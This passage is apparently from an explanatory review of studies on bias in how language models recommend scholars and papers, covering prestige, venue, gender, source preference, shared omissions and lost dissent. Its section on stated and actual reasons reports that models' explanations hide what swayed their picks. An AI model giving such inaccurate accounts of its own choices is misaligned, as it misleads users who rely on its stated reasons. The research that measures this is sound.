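*Who Gets Recommended?* also asked its three models for 50 important scholars in each area. The shares of men, white scholars and scholars from developed countries did not differ significantly from those in a benchmark list of important scholars. The share from developing countries was slightly higher, but the difference could be chance. Men dominated both lists. The models therefore reproduced the existing imbalance among prominent scholars without clearly adding to it, though a moderate bias could have gone undetected in lists this short.

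*Who Gets Cited?* tested the effect of author names directly by having models choose from supplied lists instead of recalling papers. It took 660 articles and the papers they cite, and replaced the real authors' names with invented ones that were all male or all female. Each cited paper appeared under both kinds of name in different versions of the list, so its content could not explain any difference in how often it was chosen. The models then chose the most relevant papers, usually ten.

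The study measured bias as

(m − f) / (m + f)

where m is the share of appearances under male names that led to selection, and f is the same share for female names. Zero means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.042 when the study compared male names in mostly female lists with female names in mostly male lists. In other words, a paper with male authors in the minority was about 9% more likely to be chosen than the same paper with female authors in the minority. When the names were in the majority, the advantage of male names was only about 2%.

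Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku favoured whichever gender was more common in the list, choosing that gender's papers about 3 to 6% more often, and had no consistent preference for men. No model showed a significant difference when the list was evenly split. These effects are small compared with the doubling of top-1% papers in GPT-4o's references, and all the models are now old. But a preference for the majority could matter in a field where most authors are men, because a search would usually return mostly papers by men.

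### Which scholars do models recommend?

People also ask chatbots who the experts on a subject are, and may then read only those experts' papers. Yixuan Liu, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised physicists from a dataset of 100,000. The models recognised physicists with more citations more often, and recognition also differed by gender and region.

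*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mixtral families to recommend physicists. The models often invented names and over-represented researchers whose names suggest they are white. This over-representation need not contradict *Who Gets Recommended?*, which studied another field and compared its models with a list of prominent scholars. If white researchers are over-represented among prominent scholars, a model can match that list and still misrepresent the whole field.

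A follow-up by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, covered 22 models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model the same questions twice a day for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, and checked the names in the answers against the American Physical Society's publication records. Their benchmark, LLMScholarBench, scores the mix of names in two ways.

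- **Diversity** is highest when all groups have equal shares. If p is a group's share of the list and k is the number of groups, diversity is −Σ p log p / log k.
- **Parity** is highest when the list matches the field. If q is the group's share of the field, parity is 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|.

Suppose 80% of the physicists in a field are men. A list that is 90% men has a diversity of 0.47 and a parity of 0.9. A list with equal numbers of men and women has the maximum diversity of 1, but a parity of 0.7. A more diverse list can therefore be less representative, and neither score measures whether the people listed are the right experts.

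Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search on, the lists became less diverse in gender and ethnicity, and the recommended scholars' careers became slightly more alike. Parity changed less, declining modestly on some tasks. Almost all the names were real with or without search. Search also made the lists vary more from day to day.

Raising the temperature in the 22 models without search similarly made the names vary more between runs but left diversity and parity about the same. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but more of the names failed to match a real physicist. In the two Gemini models, combining such a request with web search increased diversity less than the request alone.

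These scores don't measure how well known the people on the list are, so they are only indirect evidence about less-known work. They also rely on guessing gender and ethnicity from names. Testing two versions of Gemini is not enough to show how search affects results in general, especially when the search covers scholarly databases instead of the open web.

The wording of a prompt also affects which scholars a model names. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models in six disciplines and varied the language, location and role given in the prompt. The diversity of the names depended mainly on the location. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate but uniform lists, dominated by highly productive scholars, while prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate ones. Two people who ask the same model for experts on the same subject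 may therefore start their reading with different authors if they mention different locations.

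## Do models judge a paper by its prestige?

A model that names mostly famous papers from memory may favour them for their fame, or it may not remember the others. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) supplied the candidate papers, so the models did not need to remember them. They then tested the effect of prestige directly by keeping each paper's title and abstract fixed and changing only the record beside them.

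### Same abstracts, different records

The researchers wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics and matched each question with ten real papers: three high-prestige, three mid-prestige, two low-prestige and two recent. The model saw each paper's title, abstract, year, citation count and venue (the journal or conference that published it), and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The model had to recommend one paper and briefly justify the choice.

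Each list came in three versions, with the papers in the same order.

- **Real** records.
- **Swapped** records, in which high- and low-prestige papers traded places. For example, a paper on sentiment analysis with 767 citations, from the leading conference NAACL, exchanged records with one that had 60 citations and came from a minor venue.
- **Inflated** records, in which a middling paper received a better one. In one case its citations rose from 22 to 110 and its top author's h-index from 4 to 77.

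Eight models answered every question in all three versions and under three instructions, which produced 17,898 usable answers. Swapping the records changed 39.2% of recommendations, and inflating them changed 21.7%.

| Model | Changed by swapping | Changed by inflating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
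| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

Jinadu and colleagues call the first three frontier models, although all three were behind the leading models by December 2026. These three answered without reasoning first. The other five are small open models. The researchers separately tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. It changed 37.6% of its picks under swapping, so being commercial does not by itself explain the frontier models' lower rates.

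### How much of this is randomness?

A model that samples its answers may recommend a different paper even when the list is unchanged. Running the same prompt several times would measure this variation, but Jinadu and colleagues ran each combination only once, at the default settings, so their percentages mix the effect of prestige with ordinary randomness.

Medical researchers have measured this randomness in clinical decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when the prompt stayed the same. This rate is a model's floor, and a rate of change below it is not evidence of bias. In *Instability Floors* (2026), setting the temperature to 0 lowered one model's floor from 10.0% to 2.4%. Nobody knows the floor for choosing among ten papers,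 but the frontier models' rates under inflation, 11.6% to 15.5%, are well within the clinical range.

The swapping result is better supported because the swap also changed which kinds of paper the models chose overall. The table below groups the papers by their real prestige, regardless of the record they were given in the test.

| | High | Middle | Low | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
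| Picks with real records | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Picks with swapped records | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Picks with inflated records | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Randomness changes individual picks, but over thousands of answers it should leave these shares about the same. Swapping lowered the high-prestige papers' share by 19.6 points, so at least 19.6% of recommendations must have changed because of the swap, which is half of the 39.2%. The other half could be due to prestige, randomness or both. Under inflation the shares moved by only 3 points, so randomness could explain most of the 21.7%, although the table wouldn't show changes between papers in the same group.

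If prestige alone had mattered, the low-prestige papers would have taken the lead when they were given the high-prestige records, but they rose only to their share of the candidates. The models may have preferred the high-prestige papers' abstracts, or they may have recognised famous papers despite the altered records. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six out of ten papers after the names had been removed. They reworded the titles and abstracts to prevent this, whereas Jinadu and colleagues used the originals. If the models recognised papers from the original text, they would appear less dependent on prestige than they are.

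#### Did the changes favour prestige?

Jinadu and colleagues combined venue, h-indices, citations and affiliations into one prestige score. When swapping changed a recommendation, the new pick had the higher score only 40.9% of the time, which seems to contradict a preference for prestige.

The low figure makes most sense if it compares the first pick's real record with the second pick's altered one. More than half of the first picks were high-prestige papers, so most changes of pick would be to a lower-prestige record. Even if a model followed a prestigious record to its new paper, the two picks would tie, and a tie does not count as higher.

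When inflation changed a recommendation, 68.2% of the changes went to a higher-scoring paper. This is the study's main evidence that models are attracted to prestige, but the comparison would exaggerate that attraction, because even a random move to an inflated paper would usually count as a rise. The result also depends on how prestige is defined. The share of changes that went upwards was 72.1% when prestige was judged by venue alone, but 51.4%, no different from chance, when it was judged by citations alone.

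The models chose papers with inflated records 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. The figure was 23.6% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36.5% for Qwen 2.5. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If only one paper in ten had an inflated record, as the study describes, chance would be 10%, and 27.1% would be a large effect. And if every inflated paper came from the middle group, inflated papers could not make up 27.1% of picks, because the whole group made up only 22.8%. The rise in the middle group's share, from 20.8% to 22.8%, is a safer measure and suggests that inflation had little effect.

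### Venue, authors and affiliation

Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three of the small models to find out which signals mattered. They showed the models ten entries with the same title and abstract but different records, and used a regression to estimate how much each signal influenced the models' choice. The weights, which add up to 1, were 0.35 for venue, 0.29 for the authors' median h-index, 0.19 for the highest h-index, 0.14 for citations and 0.03 for affiliation.

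Even with identical text, the five signals together were weak predictors of which entry a model would choose. The regression's McFadden R² was 0.033, where 0 means the signals don't help at all. The signals may also rank differently for frontier models, which the pilot did not include.

Other evidence also suggests that venue matters. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve mostly small models pairs of papers with equivalent content, attributed to different journals or conferences. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. The models were therefore using venue partly as a clue to expertise in the subject, which is sensible. When the researchers replaced the names with each venue's H5-index, a version of the h-index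 covering the last five years, the models consistently preferred the higher number.

An author's affiliation seems to slightly affect how a model reviews a paper. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten published papers, and ran each combination of author, university and field 50 times so that randomness would largely average out. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The preference was more explicit in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), where Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's reviews often raised a lower-ranked affiliation as a concern. In a few cases another model, QwQ-32B, overcompensated and gave the paper from the lower-ranked institution the higher score.

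These results could be consistent with the near-zero weight of affiliation in the pilot. Affiliation may matter somewhat when it is the main sign of standing, but add almost nothing when the venue and h-indices are also visible.

### Telling the model to ignore prestige

In a third of the runs, the instruction only asked for the paper that best addressed the question. A milder "debiasing" instruction told the model to judge technical merit and disregard author fame, institution, h-index and citation counts. A stronger one told it to ignore all prestige signals, including venue, and judge only the abstract.

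Across the eight models, swapping changed 44.2% of recommendations under the neutral instruction, 41.9% under the mild one and 31.4% under the strong one. In the three frontier models, the mild instruction slightly raised the rate:

| Model | Neutral | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% |

The increase is statistically significant for the three together but not for any one of them. It may have occurred because the mild instruction left out venue, the signal with the largest weight in the pilot. A model that discounts everything else on the record may rely more on venue. The strong instruction added venue and was also more emphatic, so the experiment cannot show which change made the difference.

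The published averages imply that all three frontier models changed between 19% and 21% of their picks under the strong instruction. For GPT-5.4, this is only about one percentage point less than under the neutral instruction. If these models would change a fifth of their picks anyway, the strong instruction may have removed nearly all of the effect of prestige. If they would change far fewer, prestige still had a substantial influence.

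The same uncertainty affects the inflation test, where the strong instruction lowered the rate only from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions do not protect against inflated records. But if most of those changes were random, an instruction about prestige could not have prevented them.

#### Stated and actual reasons

The instructions changed the models' explanations more than their choices. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% under the neutral instruction to 7.6% under the strong one, a drop of 76%. The share of recommendations that changed under swapping fell by only 29%. Jinadu and colleagues call this the "say-do gap".

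Randomness probably exaggerates the gap. If 20 points of each swapping rate were random, for example, the part due to prestige would have fallen from about 24 points to 11, or by 53%, which is closer to the drop in mentions but still smaller. The count of mentions is also crude because it came from a word search that included terms such as "impactful" and "recent".

Even so, the explanations don't reliably show what influenced a choice. Venue had the largest weight in the pilot but made up less than 3% of the mentions. GPT-5.4 mentioned prestige in 8.3% of its explanations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.5%, though swapping affected both models' picks about equally. A user who reads that a model chose a paper for its "rigorous method" cannot tell whether it would have chosen the same paper from an obscure workshop.

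### Search agents prefer certain websites

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran their own web searches. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 2,536 requests for scholarly work and chose from up to ten results at a time. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All but one model ran at temperature 0, which limits randomness.

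All twelve models preferred the preprint server arXiv and the sites of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They avoided Reddit and YouTube, and generally avoided the blogging site Medium. They chose results from arXiv 16 to 34 percentage points more often than results from an average source, and results from Reddit 21 to 38 points less often.

The agents' preference is mostly for scholarly websites over informal ones, not for prestigious papers over obscure ones. Jinadu and colleagues place arXiv in their lowest tier of venues because anyone's preprint can appear there without peer review, yet it was among the agents' favourite sources. This preference would help an unknown author's preprint but hurt the same argument in a blog post.

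Song and colleagues found that the web address alone affected which results models chose. When they kept the text of two results fixed and swapped their addresses, the models chose the same text 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a favoured address. The models often chose a result from a favoured site even when it met one requirement fewer than a result from a disfavoured site. When they chose only one of the two, they picked the less suitable result 48 to 70% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 9% when the sites were reversed. But the requirements covered topic and method, not reliability, so a model that prefers a paper to a better-matching forum post may be making a reasonable choice.

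### When is prestige fair evidence?

An abstract doesn't show whether the methods were sound, and a selective journal's decision to publish is some evidence that they were. Suppose that 80% of papers in a selective journal hold up and 60% of papers elsewhere do. Given two equally good abstracts, one from each group, a reader who knows nothing else should trust the one from the selective journal more.

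Now suppose the reader checks both papers in full and finds no faults, and that this result is ten times as likely for a sound paper as for an unsound one. The probabilities rise to about 98% and 94%, so the journal's advantage shrinks from 20 points to 4. Prestige is most useful to a model that has read little, and should count for much less once it has read the whole paper. Jinadu and colleagues supplied only abstracts, so some reliance on venue was defensible if the aim was to find trustworthy work.

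Howell and colleagues accept that affiliation can be informative in ordinary life, but they call its effect in their test a bias because the manuscripts were identical. Their argument is persuasive when a reviewer has the full manuscript, but less so when a system sees only a title and a few sentences.

Models may also prefer certain sources because those sources are better on average. In Song and colleagues' scholarly searches, the websites that models preferred in matched comparisons also tended to return results that met more of the requirements, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers then trained three small models on choices between products in which one invented seller usually had the better item. Afterwards the models chose that seller 70 to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good, applying what they had learned about the seller's average quality where it no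 longer helped.

Jinadu and colleagues consider reliance on prestige a fault when the user asked for relevant content and the model chose by authority without disclosing it. It would not be a fault if the user had asked for highly cited work. Their neutral instruction asked which paper best addressed the question, and a paper's venue is much weaker evidence of that than of its reliability. A lack of prestige is also weak evidence against a new paper, which has had no time to collect citations, or against a dissenting one if the leading journals in its field reject dissent.

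Asking the model whether it relied on prestige may not help, because its explanations are unreliable on this point. Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before the model reads the paper. A tool's builders can verify that this has been done.

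## Do different models overlook the same papers?

Hiding names and citation counts stops a model from judging papers by prestige, but the model may still prefer certain kinds of abstract. If other models share that preference, asking several of them will not recover many of the papers that one overlooks.

Suppose each of ten readers has a 70% chance of missing a particular paper. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. If they always choose alike, the chance is 70%. Similarly, when many researchers in a field use AI for their reviews, one review's omissions matter less if other reviews include the missing papers.

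### 120 papers without their prestige

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested how much different models' choices of papers overlap. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept each paper's title and abstract but replaced its authors with an invented surname, assigned it a random year, and hid its venue and citation count.

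The experiment had four steps.

1. Draw 30 of the 120 papers at random. This is a panel.
2. Ask a model for a short review or position piece that cites at most ten papers from the panel.
3. Record the citations and discard any that match nothing on the panel (at most 1.2% on average for any model).
4. Pick the same number of papers from the same panel at random, as a chance baseline.

Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each worked through the same 120 panels, so each paper appeared about 30 times. Because the panels were random, a search engine's ranking could not influence the result.

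| Model | Citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
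| Chance | 15.6% | 0 |

The figure expected by chance is above 10% because luck always gives some papers more citations than others, and the top tenth consists of the luckiest papers. By December 2026, all eleven models were behind the leading ones.

Luck cannot explain the papers that a model never cited. A model that cited ten of 30 papers at random would have a 2/3 chance of omitting any given paper. Its chance of never citing a paper that appeared 30 times would be (2/3)^30, or about five in a million. Some papers appeared fewer than 30 times, which raises the average chance to about three in 100,000. Even then, a model citing at random would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of leaving any paper entirely uncited, but every model had at least two such papers.

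This result depended on the limit of ten citations. In a pilot without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from chance. A long survey with room for almost every paper may therefore show little of this preference, unlike a short review that has to leave most candidates out.

### One shared preference

For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues scored every paper by how much more or less often than chance the model cited it. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for random noise. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

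All the models saw the same panels, so one can also count how many of them cited each candidate. The last column shows the expected result if eleven models each cited a third of the candidates independently.

| Models citing the candidate | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 1.2% |
| Two or fewer | 46% | 24% |
| All eleven | 2.5% | 0.0005% |

A single model leaves out about 67% of the candidates, and eleven copies of it would leave out the same 67%. The eleven actual models together leave out 19%, so consulting all of them recovers most of what any one omits. But 19% is still about sixteen times the 1.2% that eleven independent models would leave out.

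### What the models prefer

Two tests suggest that the preference depends on the content of the abstracts. In the first, each of the eleven models reworded all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5-mini repeated the task with each reworded set. Four sets kept the meaning but changed almost all of the wording. GPT-5-mini's preferences for these correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00, after correction for noise. The correlation was lowest, at about 0.92, for two sets in which the models had summarised the abstracts instead of rewording them.

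In the second test, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record and left the invented surname, year and list position unchanged. About 97% of GPT-5-mini's preference moved with the text, and GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same result. The invented surnames also had a small influence, which is odd because they carried no information about the papers.

The models tended to favour papers on the core method over papers that apply it. Alemohammad and colleagues scored each paper by how often it used words such as "teacher", "student" and "layer", minus how often it used words such as "video", "speech" and "medical". The score had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' average preference, so it accounts for only 29% of the variation between papers. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* was among the favourites, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the least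 cited. The researchers chose the word lists themselves, after the main experiment.

This tilt may be partly sensible. The prompt was about knowledge distillation or model compression in general, and a human reviewer limited to ten papers might also put the main methods first. But a reader who wanted to know how well the technique works in medicine or speech recognition would learn little from such a review, whichever model wrote it.

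The experiment is weaker evidence about less-known and minority work. It included only papers with 50 to 500 citations, which excludes both obscure papers and classics, and all 120 papers concern one technique. The results therefore show that models agree on which papers to omit, but not that they omit obscure or dissenting ones.

### When the pool fills up with model-written papers

The rewording test doesn't rule out that a model recognises a famous idea however it is worded and has learned that people cite it. A second part of the experiment tested this better by using papers too new to be in any training text.

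Eight models from OpenAI and Google continued for eleven more rounds. After each round, the 120 papers a model had just written were added to its pool, which grew from 120 papers to 1,440. The average number of real papers on a panel of 30 fell from 30 to 2.4. Panels were still drawn at random, so citing a paper did not make it more likely to appear again.

In the final round, the models cited 63% of the real papers they saw, compared with 33% at the start. Yet real papers received only 15.6% of all citations, because each review had an average of 2.4 real papers to draw on and cited about 1.5 of them. The citation rate could rise without the preference getting stronger. If a model consistently favours real papers, each one is more likely to be cited when it competes with fewer other real papers. Comparisons within the same round support this explanation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional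 real paper on a panel lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. The real papers may also have been better, in which case the models were right to favour them.

The models' citation rates had a correlation of 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for model-written ones. Each model still had favourites among the model-written papers, but these mostly differed between models. The drop fits better with a shared memory of the real literature than with a shared taste in abstracts, which should have carried over to the model-written papers. However, model-written papers may also vary less in the qualities that models agree on. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where the preference comes from.

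### Would people agree as much?

High agreement between models is less worrying if human experts would choose the same papers. Eight researchers who knew the field completed 53 of the panels, and their citations were spread about as chance would predict. The top tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% by chance, and the number of uncited papers, two, was also close to chance. On the same panels, the models gave the top tenth 24.5 to 31.9% of theirs. The experts only picked papers, while the models also wrote a text, but the models' choices remained concentrated when they only made a list.

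One expert completed 41 of the 53 panels. Pooling people with different tastes can hide their individual preferences, but this expert's choices alone were also indistinguishable from chance. Someone with firm views about which papers matter should show some pattern, so this expert either had almost no stable preference among these papers or chose without much care. In either case, the result is weak evidence of how experts choose papers when they write their own reviews.

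Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used a much larger human sample, but they studied how people and models choose sentences rather than papers. They used 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 choices each, two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7.

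Much of that overlap comes from choosing sentences of similar length in similar places. With this effect removed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed 5.1 times as much as two readers did. They were an unusually similar pair, though. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did.

The comparison also favours agreement between models over agreement between readers. The models all had the same instruction, and the readers had none. The researchers also took each model's top 14 sentences but a random 14 of each reader's highlights. When they chose the models' sentences at random too, the multiple for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 5.1 to 3.1.

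Newer models agreed with each other more. The share of choices in common, beyond what position and length predict, was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026, compared with 0.040 for two readers. The newer models in the sample were also more often large commercial ones, so age may not be the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, where more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. The leading models of December 2026 may therefore overlook the same papers more often than the models in the citation experiment did, although nobody seems to have tested this.

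### AI agents choosing economics papers

Models that prefer the same papers do not necessarily prefer well-cited ones. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, compared a model's choices with citation counts. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked which it would read in full. He did this 500 times, starting afresh each time, and called each run an agent.

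The 500 agents chose an average of 17.3 papers each. If they had chosen at random, each paper would have been chosen about 76 times. Instead, one paper was on every agent's list and 24 were on none. The agents all used the same model, so these results show how consistent that model is, but not whether different models agree.

The agents had no limit on how many papers they could choose, so a model can be selective without one. Chupilkin told them to pick only papers they would read, not ones that just looked interesting. That instruction may explain the contrast with the distillation pilot.

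The number of agents that chose a paper was only weakly correlated with its citation count (rank correlation 0.288) and almost uncorrelated with its downloads (0.044). The papers that agents chose most often were mostly not the most cited. But Chupilkin collected the citation counts in September 2026, when the papers were less than two years old, and all the papers came from one leading journal, which narrows the range of prestige. The correlation could be higher across a whole field, where some papers are decades old and others appeared in obscure journals.

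Another 500 agents, in five groups of 100, could see how many earlier agents in their group had picked each paper. They chose fewer papers each, 14.3 on average, and covered 73 papers in total, compared with 90 without this information. In a separate test, Chupilkin added five invented picks to the starting counts of randomly chosen papers. Later agents chose these papers 60.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% when the same papers' counts started at zero. Like the effects of visible prestige, this narrowing does not depend on the papers' content. A team of agents that passes reading lists from one to the next could end up with fewer sources than the same agents working separately.

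### Does mixing models help?

One remedy is to use different models for different reviews. Alemohammad and colleagues measured the effect by counting the papers that two reviews share. If two reviews each cite ten of the 120 papers at random, they share 10 × 10 / 120, or about 0.83 papers on average. Two reviews by the same model shared about 0.50 more. Spreading the reviews evenly over all eleven models lowered this excess to 0.36, a reduction of 28%.

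The researchers then searched for the best mixture of models and tested it on panels they had not used in the search. It still had 54.6% of the average single model's excess (95% confidence interval 49 to 61%). The best mixture used only three models. Most of the improvement came from avoiding the models with the strongest preferences. The best single model had 59.7% of the average excess, so mixing added only about five to seven percentage points to the improvement.

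Another remedy is to combine several models' lists on the same panel. The vote counts show that 81% of the candidates were cited by at least one of the eleven models. Combining all eleven lists would help find neglected papers, but the result would contain about 24 of the 30 candidates, and someone would still have to decide which deserve space.

#### Pairs of models and whole groups

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often a whole group will miss the same paper. For example, there could be three readers, Ann, Ben and Cat, and four equally common types of paper.

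| Type of paper | Who misses it in case A | Who misses it in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Nobody |
| 2 | Only Ann | Ann and Ben |
| 3 | Only Ben | Ann and Cat |
| 4 | Only Cat | Ben and Cat |

In both cases, each reader misses half of the papers, and any two readers have a quarter of the papers that they both miss, as they would if they missed papers independently. But all three readers miss the same quarter of the papers in case A, while in case B they never all miss the same paper.

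Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and measured how much it matters with 67 models. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve those problems, just as no vote or combined list can include a paper that every model left out. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need a list of relevant papers that did not come from the models.

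Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors more independent. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The combinations that helped most paired a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one.

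#### Where mixing works better

Mixing models has worked better in screening, where they apply explicit criteria and can keep as many papers as qualify. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews. In a sample of 800 abstracts, 66 pairings of two models, or of a model and a person, caught every eligible paper. This is weaker evidence of independent errors than it appears, because GPT-3.5, with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, caught every eligible paper by itself, though it also accepted most of the ineligible ones. Any pairing that included GPT-3.5 and kept every paper either member accepted would therefore catch all the eligible papers too.

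This is tolerable in screening, where the only harm from a wrongly accepted paper is the time someone spends reading it. But in a review limited to ten papers, each paper added displaces another.

#### Different topics instead of different models

Giving agents different topics may increase variety more than changing the model. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on six models search a fixed collection of papers and write research proposals in four areas of computer science. They compared the proposals' references with those in papers people published in the same areas in 2026. When each agent received its own topic, the references cited by four of the six models were up to three times as diverse as those in the human-written papers. Agents given only the general area usually cited a less diverse set of papers than people did.

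The threefold figure may be too favorable to the agents, because references tend to repeat more as a collection grows, and each group wrote only 300 proposals, compared with 1,136 to 5,188 human papers per area. The added variety also did not bring the agents much closer to what specialists cite. Across all the models and instructions, the proposals' references matched those of human papers only about 26% as well as human papers' references matched one another.

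## Do AI-written reviews lose disagreement?

The experiments so far recorded which papers a model chose. But a review can cite a dissenting paper and still describe it in a way that hides the dissent.

### Nine studies against one

Imagine ten studies of whether free school breakfasts raise test scores. Nine compare pupils who signed up with pupils who didn't, and each finds that those who signed up scored about 5 points higher. The tenth assigns schools to the programme at random and estimates a gain of 0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 2.

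A summary could omit the dissenting study:

> Research consistently shows that free school breakfasts raise test scores by about 5 points.

It could mention the study:

> Most studies find that free school breakfasts raise test scores by about 5 points, although one found no effect.

Or it could explain why the study disagrees:

> Nine studies found that pupils who signed up for free breakfasts scored about 5 points higher, but these pupils may have differed from their classmates in other ways. The only study that assigned schools at random found no gain, and its data rule out a gain as large as 5 points.

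A reader who only learns that one study found no effect will probably take it for a fluke, because nine to one sounds like a decisive vote. But families who sign up may also be the ones who help with homework, so their children might have scored higher anyway. Each of the nine results is then

result = true effect + sign-up bias + random error

Averaging k such studies shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √k but does not reduce the bias. A simple average of all ten results is 4.5 points, even if the true effect is zero.

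The nine may not be independent either, since several could analyse the same survey. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) warns that many documents can come from one underlying source, and cites earlier evidence that repetition influences models' decisions.

### Refilling the citations that researchers wrote

Liu and colleagues, whose masked-citation study found that models favour popular papers, also tested whether models keep researchers' disagreements. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and removed sentences that contained citations. For each gap, they gave six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, the paper's title, the section heading, and the sentences just before and after. Each model wrote a replacement and chose papers to cite. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every original and replacement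 sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it.

In one case, the researchers had cited evidence that language models lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and wrote that language models can show this ability.

Contrasting sentences made up 19% of the originals but only 10.7 to 17.2% of the replacements, depending on the model. Models replaced a contrasting sentence with another contrasting one 34.6 to 50.6% of the time and with a supporting one 12.5 to 31.1% of the time. They replaced a supporting sentence with a contrasting one much less often, in 3.6 to 7.6% of cases.

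Some of this loss would occur even if the models had no preference for agreement. The neighbouring sentences often don't show that the author is about to disagree, and 60% of the original sentences merely mentioned a paper, so a model that always made the most likely guess would write too few contrasting sentences. But it would also write too few supporting sentences, which were almost as rare, at 21%. Five of the six models wrote a larger share of supporting sentences than the researchers had, up to 41%, which suggests that these models do favour agreement.

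GPT-5.1 still wrote too few contrasting sentences when it had more context. In a sample where a third of the original sentences were contrasting, about 10% of the model's were contrasting when it saw only the neighbouring sentences. The share stayed between 10 and 11% when it also saw the whole paragraph and the abstract, or when it could search the web.

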